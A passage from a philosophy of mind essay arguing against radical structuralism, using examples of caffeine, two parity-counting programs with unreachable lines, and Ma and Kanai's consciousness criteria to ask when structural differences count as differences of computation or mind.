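This is a good reason to believe in some unnoticed differences, but it depends on how caffeine works. Caffeine blocks the receptors through which adenosine slows neurons down, and a smaller dose blocks fewer of them. We infer a small effect on experience from a small effect on the brain's activity. We can't make the same inference if a structural difference has no effect at all on that activity. The caffeine case therefore supports taking small causes seriously, which many functionalists would accept, but it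 doesn't support the claim that structure matters when it causes nothing relevant.

### The two programs

Radical structuralism implies that the two parity programs carry out different computations, because one has extra lines and they run on different processors. It also implies that a single parity program on a single phone could carry out a different computation each time it starts, because the operating system may put it in a different part of memory. Calling the result "a slightly different state" makes this sound less strange, but we would still need a reason to call the difference computational, since every step of the count is the same.

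None of the arguments for radical structuralism gives a reason to count the unreachable lines as a difference of mind. Not knowing how finely to describe a mind doesn't show that the right description is fine enough to include them. The slide towards an exact duplicate works only if each step has a relevant effect, and the lines may have none under ordinary inputs. The argument from observers shows at most that "even" and "odd" are conventional names for what the two programs keep track of.

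Neither small counter is a candidate for consciousness under Ma and Kanai's criteria, because each has just one letter that matters and so seems to fail C2 for the same reason as the metal strip. A vastly larger program might pass. If we take its variables to be the ones in the written program and allow only disturbances that ordinary running could produce, adding an unreachable line doesn't change how those variables constrain each other. Neither does moving the program to another processor, as long as the compiler preserves the variables and their effects. If we take the variables to be the voltages in the circuits, the move probably changes the organisation. So a functionalist who thinks the change of processor matters to the mind has to explain why a mind should depend on the circuits' variables instead of the program's.
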